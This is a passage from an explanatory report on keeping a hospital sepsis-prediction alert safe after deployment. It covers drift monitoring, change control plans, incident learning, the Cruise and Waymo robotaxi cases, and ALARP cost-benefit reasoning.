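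The rule can miss a fall in sensitivity if the number of cases also falls. If sepsis cases halved while sensitivity fell to 60%, the alert would still miss 100 cases a year and S_t would show nothing unusual. The hospital therefore has to adjust μ₀ for the number of cases. The rule is also slow to detect changes in small groups. In the group with 50 cases a year, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% adds only about 0.4 misses a month. With k at 0.2, S_t would take more than a year to reach even 3. Hospitals that use the same model could detect such a change sooner by pooling their results.

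*PRIME 2.0* recommends finding the precise cause of an alarm before changing the model. Engineers can start by running last year's patient records through the current software. If the scores differ from the originals, the software has changed. If the scores match, the engineers can test the same blood samples on the old and new analysers, then look for changes in patients or practice.

The right response depends on the cause. If the new analyser reads too high, the laboratory should correct the readings, because retraining the model would build the error into its weights. If sepsis has become rarer, recalibration may be enough. If patients' symptoms have changed, the developers may have to retrain the model and repeat every pre-release test. While they work, the hospital can restrict the alert to certain wards, return to an earlier version or switch it off.

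### Outcomes that arrive late

If reviewers confirmed each sepsis diagnosis two months after the patient left hospital, the monitoring alarm would come in month 8 instead of month 6. At a sensitivity of 70%, the sepsis alert would miss about eight more patients than expected in those two months. The delay can be much longer in other settings, such as breast screening, where a cancer that the software missed may not be found until the next round, often two years later.

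Indicators available the same day, such as the number of alerts and the share of missing blood results, can reveal a broken data connection within hours. But *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect indicators may miss drift that matters to patients. When sepsis cases halve in the example above, the number of alerts falls by only 13%, from 1,350 to 1,175, while the share of alerts that are correct falls by almost half. A hospital should use same-day indicators to decide when to review records early, not to replace the review.

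### When a successful alert looks like a false alarm

An alert can also prevent the outcome it predicts, which makes it look less accurate the more patients it helps. Suppose early antibiotics stop 100 of the 400 correctly flagged patients from meeting the criteria for sepsis. The records would show 300 correct alerts instead of 400, so the measured share of correct alerts would be 22% instead of 30%, and the measured sensitivity 75% instead of 80%. If staff prevented 200 cases, the measured sensitivity would fall to 67%.

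Retraining on these records could harm patients. The records label the 100 successfully treated patients as not having sepsis, so the new model would learn to give similar patients lower scores. Next year it might raise no alert for such patients, and they would get their antibiotics late.

The bias can also go the other way. An alert may prompt blood tests that reveal mild sepsis nobody would otherwise have recorded, which makes the alert look more accurate. A hospital usually can't tell from routine records which effect is larger.

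There are several partial remedies:

- Doctors can review a sample of records, without seeing whether the alert fired, and judge whether each patient was developing sepsis when treatment began.
- Researchers can count a result that later treatment does not change, such as bacteria in a blood sample taken before antibiotics. This misses the many sepsis patients whose blood tests find no bacteria.
- The hospital can withhold a random share of alerts and compare the two groups of patients.

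Withholding alerts gives the clearest answer, but it is hard to justify once staff believe the alert saves lives. It is easier to justify for patients whose scores are just above the threshold, since the threshold could reasonably have been set slightly higher. Reviewing records and measuring the time to antibiotics is probably the best most hospitals can do.

### Safety performance indicators

The alert can also become unsafe because an assumption in its safety case stops being true, even if the model performs as before. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products such as self-driving cars, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and engineers have to correct the system or the argument.

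The safety argument for a self-driving car might claim that the car keeps a safe distance from pedestrians. The indicator for this claim would count how often the car comes closer than the limit. If this happened more often than permitted, engineers would investigate even if nobody had been hurt, so they could find the weakness before a crash. Ordinary performance figures, such as average journey time, do not test the safety argument.

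The hospital requires staff to recognise 88% of sepsis cases in time, and the earlier fault tree determines the first two thresholds below. The hospital would have to choose the other two.

| Assumption in the safety case | Indicator | The claim fails if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses act on 90% of correct alerts | Share of correct alerts that staff act on in time | Below 88% |
| The model and the staff miss different patients | Share of the alert's misses that staff recognise in time | Below 56% |
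| The hospital uses the alert only on adult general wards | Number of alerts for other patients | Above 0 |
| Laboratory results arrive while still current | Share of results that arrive more than an hour late | Above 5% |

The first claim has already failed, since the audited figure was 60%. The second indicator takes time to become reliable. With 100 misses a year, a measured figure of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so after a year the hospital could not be sure that the true figure was above 56%. The hospital also cannot use indicators to test assumptions that nobody wrote down.

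### How many hospitals monitor their AI

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI do some monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government report, found in a survey that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024. Of these, 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% answered "don't know".

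These figures may be too favourable. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and although the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as size, hospitals that take monitoring seriously may have been more likely to reply. The published results also don't show what the monitoring involved or whether it found any problems.

Interviews suggest that monitoring is often basic. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports that most institutions used improvised methods. A senior doctor in charge of information systems at one large medical centre said that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had since settled on checking once a year, "at least for right now". If the sepsis alert's sensitivity fell to 60% just after an annual check, the alert would miss 100 more patients before the next check.

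Unclear responsibility may be part of the problem. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI held more than one group accountable for evaluating it, such as a committee and department heads. Several groups can catch more mistakes than one, but each may assume that another is doing the evaluation.

There is little evidence on what monitoring finds. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies across many sectors, found many proposed designs but few tests in realistic use. National incident reports can't supply the missing evidence because, according to *AEGIS*, a gradual loss of accuracy does not have to be reported to the FDA.

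### Learning from new kinds of case

Monitoring also reveals cases that the developers did not foresee. The National Academies conclude that systems in open environments need an "outer loop", in which engineers detect new kinds of case, collect data on them and retrain the system to handle them.

Suppose the hospital starts to offer a new cancer treatment that causes fever and low blood pressure without infection. Nurses notice that nearly every patient who receives it sets off the sepsis alert. Because some of these patients will also develop infections, the hospital has doctors assess them separately until the developers have a better model. Reviewers label the patients' records, and the developers add them to the training data. A separate team then tests the new version on cancer patients whose records were not used in training and on all the earlier patient groups, because retraining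 can improve results for one group and worsen them for another.

The National Academies note that the rest of the system may have to change too. A self-driving car that has learned to recognise a new kind of vehicle must also be able to drive near it. The hospital might need new instructions on which tests nurses should order for patients on the cancer drug.

### Predetermined change control plans

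In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid a separate application for each update with a predetermined change control plan, which the regulator approves in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, which for the sepsis alert might look like this:

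| Part | Purpose | For the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Lists the planned changes | Retrain the model once a year, with the same inputs, to reduce false alerts |
| Modification protocol | Sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change | Test on at least 246 new sepsis cases from each group, and accept the new version only if specificity rises and sensitivity is at least 80% in every group |
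| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how to control the risks | Nurses answer fewer false alerts, but one group might do worse, so the tests cover each group and hospitals can restore the old version |

The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. If the new version passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

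A planned change can also require a new application if the manufacturer doesn't test it the way the plan specifies. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer of ventilator software has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. This rule is strict, but it stops a company from choosing an easier test after seeing poor results.

A company has already updated a device in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the company compared the two in each subgroup of patients.

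Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 (16.7%) of 168 devices authorised in 2024. The studies used different samples, and unreliable records may explain some of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

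Use is growing. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 devices in 2025. However, none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. A hospital may therefore know that a manufacturer is allowed to retrain a model but not what would prompt the retraining.

The plans also cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* makes this criticism of a European proposal to introduce the plans into device law. The sepsis alert's developers could plan for yearly retraining, but probably not for a cancer treatment that did not yet exist.

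### Fixed, updated or continuously learning?

Developers can leave a model fixed, update it from time to time or let it keep learning from new patients.

| | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Test results continue to apply to the version in use, and every hospital has the same one | Accuracy may decline as patients and practice change |
| Periodically updated | Developers can correct drift and test each version before release | Each update costs money and can introduce new errors, and drift continues between updates |
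| Continuously learning | The model can adapt quickly, and separately for each hospital | It may move away from the version that the regulator reviewed, and it can learn from misleading outcomes |

Supporters of continuous learning reasonably argue that a fixed model is not automatically the safe choice. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes that the cost of a new assessment often leads European manufacturers to sell fixed models, even though adaptive ones could compensate for gradual changes.

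The strongest reason for caution is that testing requires so much data. Collecting 246 new sepsis cases from the small group would take this hospital about five years. Testing even a yearly update therefore requires data from other hospitals, and nobody could apply the same standard to a model that changed every night. Automatic checks could still block an update that made overall results much worse, but they would probably miss harm to a small group.

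Continuous learning makes more sense when outcomes arrive quickly, the system's output doesn't alter them, and a single error does little damage. Software that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need tomorrow nearly meets these conditions, because staff learn the actual number a day later. The sepsis alert meets none of them. Its developers would do better to keep each version fixed, monitor it closely, and release a new one when an investigation shows that retraining would help.

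## Learning from incidents and organising improvement

Monitoring can show a hospital that its sepsis alert is missing more patients. Someone then has to find the cause, change something and check that the change worked, and a busy organisation can easily drop any of these jobs. Airlines assign them through a safety management system, which is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding, controlling and learning from risks. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, divides such a system into four parts:

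| Part | What it covers | For the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Managers' commitments, named responsibilities and the treatment of staff who report mistakes | The medical director answers for the alert and can switch it off |
| Safety risk management | Finding hazards, judging the risks and choosing controls | A team keeps the hazard log and chooses safeguards |
| Safety assurance | Checking that the controls work and watching for changes | Auditors measure how often staff act on correct alerts |
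| Safety promotion | Training and communication | Nurses learn what the hospital did about the problems they reported |

Most hospitals already have some version of each part, but problems often arise when findings from one part aren't used in another. For example, an audit may find that staff act in time on only 60% of correct alerts, but nobody updates the hazard log.

### One near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the sepsis alert fires at 6.50 p.m. for a man on a general ward. The alert goes to the day nurse's phone while she is handing over eight patients before her shift ends at 7. She puts the phone on its charger without opening the alert. At 7.30 a doctor visiting the next bed happens to notice that the man is confused. The patient gets antibiotics at 7.45, within the recommended hour, and recovers.

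Later that evening the night nurse finds the unopened alert and reports it. It is more useful for an investigator to ask whether another nurse would have done the same as the day nurse than to ask only why she ignored her phone, which would probably end in a reminder to everyone to check their phones. According to the system's records, about 56 of its 1,350 alerts a year arrive in the half-hour around either of the two daily shift changes, and about 17 of these are correct. Last year staff acted in time on only 5 of the 17.

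The team adds the hazard to its log, with the constraint that every alert must reach a nurse who will still be on duty an hour later. The team then needs a fix, which hospitals often test with a plan-do-study-act cycle. In this cycle, a team plans a small change and predicts its effect, tries it, compares the result with the prediction, and then adopts, alters or abandons the change.

In the first cycle, the software forwards any unopened alert to the nurse in charge after ten minutes. The team predicts that staff will open at least 90% of alerts within 15 minutes. Real alerts at shift changes are too rare for a quick trial, so for two weeks the team sends one ward a test alert for an imaginary patient at every shift change. Staff open only 15 of the 28 in time, because the nurse in charge is in the handover meeting too. In the second cycle, the software puts unopened alerts at the top of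 the list that both nurses read at handover. Staff open 26 of 28 in time, and the hospital introduces the change on every ward.

Staff can open an alert without treating the patient, so the team also checks whether they act in time. Over the next year, staff do so for 12 of the 17 correct alerts at shift changes, up from 5. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a rise, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 87%.

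The gain for the whole hospital is small. Staff had failed to act in time on 160 correct alerts a year, and only 12 of those came at shift changes, so the fix raises the overall figure from 60% to about 62%. Near misses draw attention to problems that someone happened to notice, which may not be the most common. The hospital still has to find out what went wrong with the other 148 alerts.

Other hospitals that use the model should hear about the hazard as well as the fix. A hospital with three shifts a day has more handovers to worry about, while one that shows its alerts on a shared screen may not have the problem.

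### When teams skip the cycle

The plan-do-study-act method works only if teams go through the cycle, and they often don't. *Systematic review of the application of the plan–do–study–act method to improve quality in healthcare* (Taylor, McNicholas and colleagues, 2014) examined 73 articles about projects that used the method. Only 14 fully documented a sequence of repeated cycles. Of the 47 that described their cycles in enough detail for a full analysis, only 7 reported using data collected at least monthly to guide the cycles. Some teams may have done more than they wrote down. In the example, a team that stopped after the first cycle would have given every ward a remedy that failed almost half the time.

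People are tempted to skip the "study" step because it produces nothing visible. A manager can announce a new alert rule immediately, but finding out that it doesn't work takes weeks, and the news is unwelcome.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The night nurse's report started the process, and she might not have filed it if she had expected the hospital to punish her colleague. Aviation dealt with this problem after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to approach the airport allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but there was no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

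The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential safety reports since 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

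Reporting is therefore in the pilot's own interest, which probably explains much of the system's success. NASA has received more than two million reports. It warns airlines and airports about urgent hazards and publishes lessons in a newsletter, so pilots can see that someone reads their reports. NASA can use the reports to discover problems but not to measure how common they are, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report.

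American medicine has a partial equivalent in a 2005 federal law that keeps certain reports from hospitals to patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits. The reporting system was not designed to trace faults in a particular version of a learned model.

### What the FDA's reports leave out

The FDA's MAUDE database is the main public source on device problems in the United States. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. The near miss in the example would probably never appear there, because the patient was unharmed and the alert had worked as designed.

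Even the reports that arrive are often unusable. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use machine learning. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the machine learning itself, and that another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 events from the same database. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% involved how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. This is a good reason to doubt a reporting system built mainly around malfunctions. The shift-change hazard is a problem of use, so a manufacturer looking for a defect in the alert would not find one.

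Handley and colleagues call for a more comprehensive approach than patient safety reports alone. An American executive order of October 2023 asked for a central repository of clinical errors involving AI, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Britain has instead tightened its existing system, requiring manufacturers since June 2025 to report most serious incidents within 15 days. Its device regulator also set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, which asked for evidence on how manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians should share responsibility.

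Faster reporting helps only if the reports are usable. A report on the sepsis alert should include the records that engineers need to trace any missed case, the time of the alert, and what staff did next. The software could fill in most of this, leaving the nurse to describe what happened in a sentence or two.

### Cruise and the San Francisco collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The car ran over her and stopped. It misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it set off again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

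People working for Cruise knew almost at once that one of its robotaxis had dragged a woman. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the response from an outside investigation that the company commissioned. Contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening. Yet the crisis team in San Francisco had to work out for itself, early the next morning, that the car had dragged her.

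Cruise then left the dragging out of its accounts of the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees did not mention it when they described the crash to NHTSA that morning. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. The written report that afternoon also left it out. Cruise gave NHTSA the video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

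California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars. Fortune (2024) reports that the affair also led to a purge of the company's leadership and the loss of about a quarter of its jobs. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year for three years. The criminal charge concerned the report, not the collision. Protected reporting in aviation makes a similar distinction, since it protects people who admit a mistake but not those who conceal one.

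Cruise also recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how their software responded after a collision. Whether the change would have worked is unknown, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the business had resumed driverless service.

The commissioned investigation had its own large gap, because it explicitly excluded safety engineering and dealt instead with who knew what and whether Cruise had obeyed the rules. Koopman draws many engineering lessons from its evidence. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time. It could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she was thrown back into the lane. It also moved off again before remote staff could assess the scene. This was another case of harm in which investigators found no hardware or software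 failure.

Some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical", even though one had just happened. Under a good safety management system, staff would have recorded the scenario in the hazard log.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's robotaxis began to break this rule in the autumn of 2025. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were designed not to hold up buses, and a new software release had changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as in the way and drive on.

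| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the new release across most of its fleet |
| 22 September | A car passes a school bus with its stop arm out, the first case Waymo later links to the release |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in every affected car |
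| 20 November | The Austin school district asks Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which already have the fix |
| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Parts of this response were good. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first event, its engineers identified a cause within weeks, and a named committee had authority to act outside the normal release schedule. Waymo updated the last car eight weeks after the first known event.

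The check on the fix was much weaker. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote to reassure the school district on 5 November. In one of the violations, a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that did not have the update yet. But Waymo gave its reassurance on the day installation began, before it could know how the fix would perform on the road.

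Waymo declined to stop operating during school bus hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its fixes were sufficient. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026). Four of these came in roughly the last six school weeks, compared with an average of 1.5 a week in the autumn. The update therefore probably reduced the violations but did not end them.

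The January incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly and queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, so the situation may have been confusing, or those drivers may have been careless. Either way, a software change that made cars disregard whether they were blocking a bus could not have prevented this.

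Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, doubts that the recall filing identified the whole cause even in the autumn, because in many of the videos the cars did not visibly slow down or stop. He counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes. That seems too harsh, since the recall was a formal filing about software already in the cars. His main proposal, which is stronger, is that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational domain until it could handle them. School districts publish where and when buses pick up children, so Waymo could have avoided those roads at those times.

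The school district's police also compared the robotaxis with human drivers. About 98% of people who received a ticket for passing a school bus in the autumn term did not get a second one. "The Waymos were not learning," an officer told the Texas Tribune (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because a robotaxi meets far more buses than a commuter does, and all Waymo cars in effect count as one driver. But shared software should be an advantage, since one good fix can correct thousands of cars overnight.

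Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA has identified came after Waymo said its software fix was complete. This is evidence against the fix, but it is not conclusive, because the period after the fix was probably much longer than the two months before it, so the rate could have fallen even though the total grew. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total confidential. The new inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed.

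Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If so, its later changes may have worked. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby. The number of violations per stopped school bus encountered would be better evidence, and Waymo's cars have the sensors to measure this.

Hospitals can repeat Waymo's November mistake by checking that they have removed one cause instead of checking whether the hazard has become rarer. If the sepsis team had counted only unopened alerts, it would have declared success at 26 out of 28 without checking whether patients got antibiotics sooner.

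### Who owns which task

In both road cases, one company built the software, owned the cars and employed or hired the remote staff. A hospital product may involve four organisations. Suppose the sepsis alert also uses another company's language model to read nurses' notes. Laws and contracts differ, but a sensible division would be:

| Task | Owner | What the owner needs from others |
|---|---|---|
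| Announce changes and known faults in the language model | Model developer | Contact details for every device maker that uses it |
| Keep the product's hazard log, fix the product and warn every customer | Device maker | Incident reports from hospitals and version records from the model developer |
| Protect today's patients, if necessary by switching the alert off | Hospital | Prompt warnings from the device maker |
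| Investigate how staff used the alert | Hospital | The alert's records from the device maker |
| Look for patterns across products, and act if a company won't | Regulator | Reports that identify the product and version |
| Check that a fix worked | Device maker across all sites, hospital on its own wards | Patient outcomes from hospitals |

This is most likely to break down in the third column. Cruise's contractors had the crucial fact within seconds, but it took hours to reach the crisis team that needed it, even though both were working for the same company. When the two sides are separate companies with separate lawyers, the contract should specify who must tell whom, and how quickly.

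EASA suggests that aviation regulators ask who remains responsible for a decision when automation is advanced, and how companies will detect and manage incidents after deployment. It also suggests they ask what expertise, documents and audit access they need themselves. A regulator that can't examine a device's alert records has to accept the manufacturer's explanation of an incident.

Software can pass some of this information along automatically, for instance by attaching the model version to every incident report. In their review, Nirujan and colleagues found many tools that detect problems or keep records, but few that connect their findings to the people accountable for acting on them.

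### Hospitals without a safety team

All this takes staff, and many small hospitals have none to spare. They also have too little data. A hospital with 400 admissions and 20 sepsis cases a year would get about 54 alerts a year. About two of them would come at a shift change, and of those, only about two every three years would be correct, so staff could investigate every incident carefully and never find the pattern.

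Small hospitals therefore need to share the work. Several could jointly employ a safety officer and pool their reports. The device maker could also search all its customers' alert records for patterns such as slow responses at shift changes. Device makers have a commercial reason to play down what they find, so the pooled results should also go to an independent body, such as a regional health authority or a patient safety organisation.

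Some tasks have to be done on site. EASA advises aviation authorities that are new to AI to begin with a few manageable steps, such as finding out where AI is already in use and setting up an internal contact point. A small hospital could also start small, with one named person who receives reports, a form that takes two minutes, a senior nurse on every shift who is allowed to switch the alert off, and a written fallback for when it is off.

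A hospital that can't manage even this probably should not use the alert, but fewer patients would then get timely help. If staff recognise 60% of cases in time unaided, and 79% with the alert at the audited response rate, about four more of the 20 patients each year get timely help when the alert is used. Paying for a shared safety officer seems better than leaving those patients without that help.

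## How much safety improvement is justified

A shared safety officer costs money, and so do extra nurses, better models and larger tests. No hospital can pay for every improvement, so it needs a rule for deciding when it has reduced risk far enough. Engineers and regulators mainly use three:

| Rule | What the organisation has to show |
|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth |
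| At least as safe | The new system is no more dangerous than the one it replaces, or than a similar one already in use |
| Positive risk balance | The new system prevents more harm than it causes |

These rules can give different answers. Staff recognise 60% of sepsis cases in time unaided and about 79% with the hospital's present alert. Suppose a vendor offers a cheaper alert with which staff would recognise 75%. If its false alarms do little damage, it has a positive risk balance compared with no alert. But it is worse than the present alert, so it fails the second rule. ALARP may require the hospital to do better than even the present alert.

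The second rule is familiar on the railways. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), a review by Britain's rail regulator, ORR, says the risk of a significant change can be judged by following codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk directly. Comparison avoids the need to agree on how much risk is tolerable, but a hospital that recognises few sepsis cases now would set itself a very low standard by using it.

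### The test of gross disproportion

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as the same test as ALARP. The test's meaning comes from a 1949 coal mining case, in which the Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer may therefore have to adopt a measure even if it costs more than its benefits are worth.

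The disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to benefit at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for it. The usual rule of thumb, from evidence HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into a nuclear power station, is a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. ORR found that few train operators use a fixed factor, though Transport for London and ScotRail typically use 3.

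According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an organisation cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. The organisation's ability to afford a safety measure is also irrelevant to whether the measure is justified.

Rail companies have used the test to reject measures as well as to adopt them. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) describes three recommendations from accident investigators that Network Rail put through its cost-benefit tool. The company rejected a change to existing train protection equipment as not reasonably practicable, partly because it would not have dealt with the slippery rails involved in the accident. It accepted two recommendations on managing trees and other vegetation because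 the safety benefit outweighed the cost. Under ALARP, it would have had to act on them even if the cost had been somewhat higher than the benefit.

### An upgrade for the sepsis alert

Medical devices are subject to their own rules on acceptable risk, but the hospital can still use the method. Suppose an upgrade sends every unopened alert to a dedicated sepsis nurse, and the share of correct alerts that staff act on in time rises from 60% to 73%. By the earlier formula, about 20 more patients a year get timely help. If one in 20 of them would otherwise have died because of the delay, the upgrade prevents about one death a year.

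To compare that with a cost, the hospital needs a value for a prevented fatality. ORR gives £2,467,000 for 2024, which the Department for Transport endorses. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives a similar figure of £2,411,659 for a road death. RSSB, the railways' safety body, revised the rail value during 2025–26, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*, so a hospital making a real decision should look up the latest one.

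This figure measures how much people value a slightly lower chance of dying. *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending, stresses that it does not put a price on anyone's life. One death a year among 10,000 admissions is a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each patient, so the figure works out at about £247 per patient for removing that risk.

With a disproportion factor of 3, the most the hospital can be required to spend is:

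1 death a year × £2,467,000 × 3 = £7.4 million a year

Above that limit, the hospital may decline the upgrade. The true limit is somewhat higher, because HSE also counts injuries, and some patients who survive late treatment suffer lasting damage. The hospital may include the cost of training and running the upgrade, but HSE requires it to subtract savings, such as those from shorter stays in intensive care.

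For most software, this test gives a clear result. If having a sepsis nurse on duty day and night costs £400,000 a year, the hospital would have to pay for this even if it prevented only one death every 18 years.

### When the number of deaths is uncertain

The figure of one death a year is the weakest number in the calculation, since the evidence on how much an hour's delay matters is poor. The table shows the spending limit if the estimate is three times too high or three times too low:

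| Deaths prevented | Limit with a factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every three years | £1.6 million a year | £2.5 million | £8.2 million |
| One a year | £4.9 million | £7.4 million | £24.7 million |
| Three a year | £14.8 million | £22.2 million | £74.0 million |

Suppose the hospital could get the same improvement only by hiring nurses for every ward, at £10 million a year. On the central estimate, the cost is about four times the benefit, which is more than a factor of 3 allows, so the hospital may decline. But if the nurses would prevent three deaths a year, it has to hire them.

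Under HSE's checklist, if an input could be wrong by a factor of three, exceeding the disproportion factor by less than that is not a convincing reason to refuse. Here the cost is only 1.35 times the limit, so to refuse, the hospital would need better evidence or would have to show that its estimate was already cautious. It could refuse comfortably only if the cost were above £22.2 million.

This errs on the side of safety, which seems right for a company that profits from exposing other people to a risk. It is harder to defend in a hospital with a fixed budget. Suppose £30,000 spent elsewhere in the health service buys one extra year of healthy life. Then £7.4 million would buy about 250 such years, whereas spending it to prevent one sepsis death might give the patient ten. A hospital that spent up to the ALARP limit could do more harm than good by cutting other treatments. Before it applies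 a factor of 3, or even 1, to an expensive measure, it should therefore work out what it would have to give up.

### Why yesterday's design stops being acceptable

The amount of safety improvement that is justified also changes over time, because the costs and benefits of safety measures change. IMechE's *How engineering firms balance safety measures and cost* recommends regular, structured reviews for this reason. Suppose a hospital could prevent one death a year only by having a team of nurses watch every patient around the clock, at a cost of £9 million a year. It would be allowed to decline. If wearable sensors could prevent the same death five years later for £1 million a year, the hospital would have to buy them, even though its wards were no more dangerous than before.

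Good practice changes in the same way. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) says this can happen because controls get better or cheaper, because people learn more about a hazard, or because they stop accepting the old level of risk. When a standard rises, the owner of an existing plant must examine whether the plant can meet it, and must upgrade if that is reasonably practicable. By this reasoning, a hospital still running the first version of Epic's sepsis model would need a good reason for not upgrading, because the second version was more accurate at all four health systems that compared them.

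Older systems get some allowance. HSE accepts that adding a safeguard later can cost more than including it in the original design, and that the installation can be dangerous. The remaining life of the system also matters. If sensors that prevent one death a year cost £8 million to install, the spending limit is about £74 million for a hospital building with ten years left, but only £7.4 million for one that will close in a year, so the hospital may leave the second building as it is.

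In theory this duty has no end, as developers sometimes complain, but each improvement leaves less risk to remove. Once an upgrade would prevent only one death in a century, the hospital can refuse to pay more than about £74,000 a year for it.

### The cost of waiting

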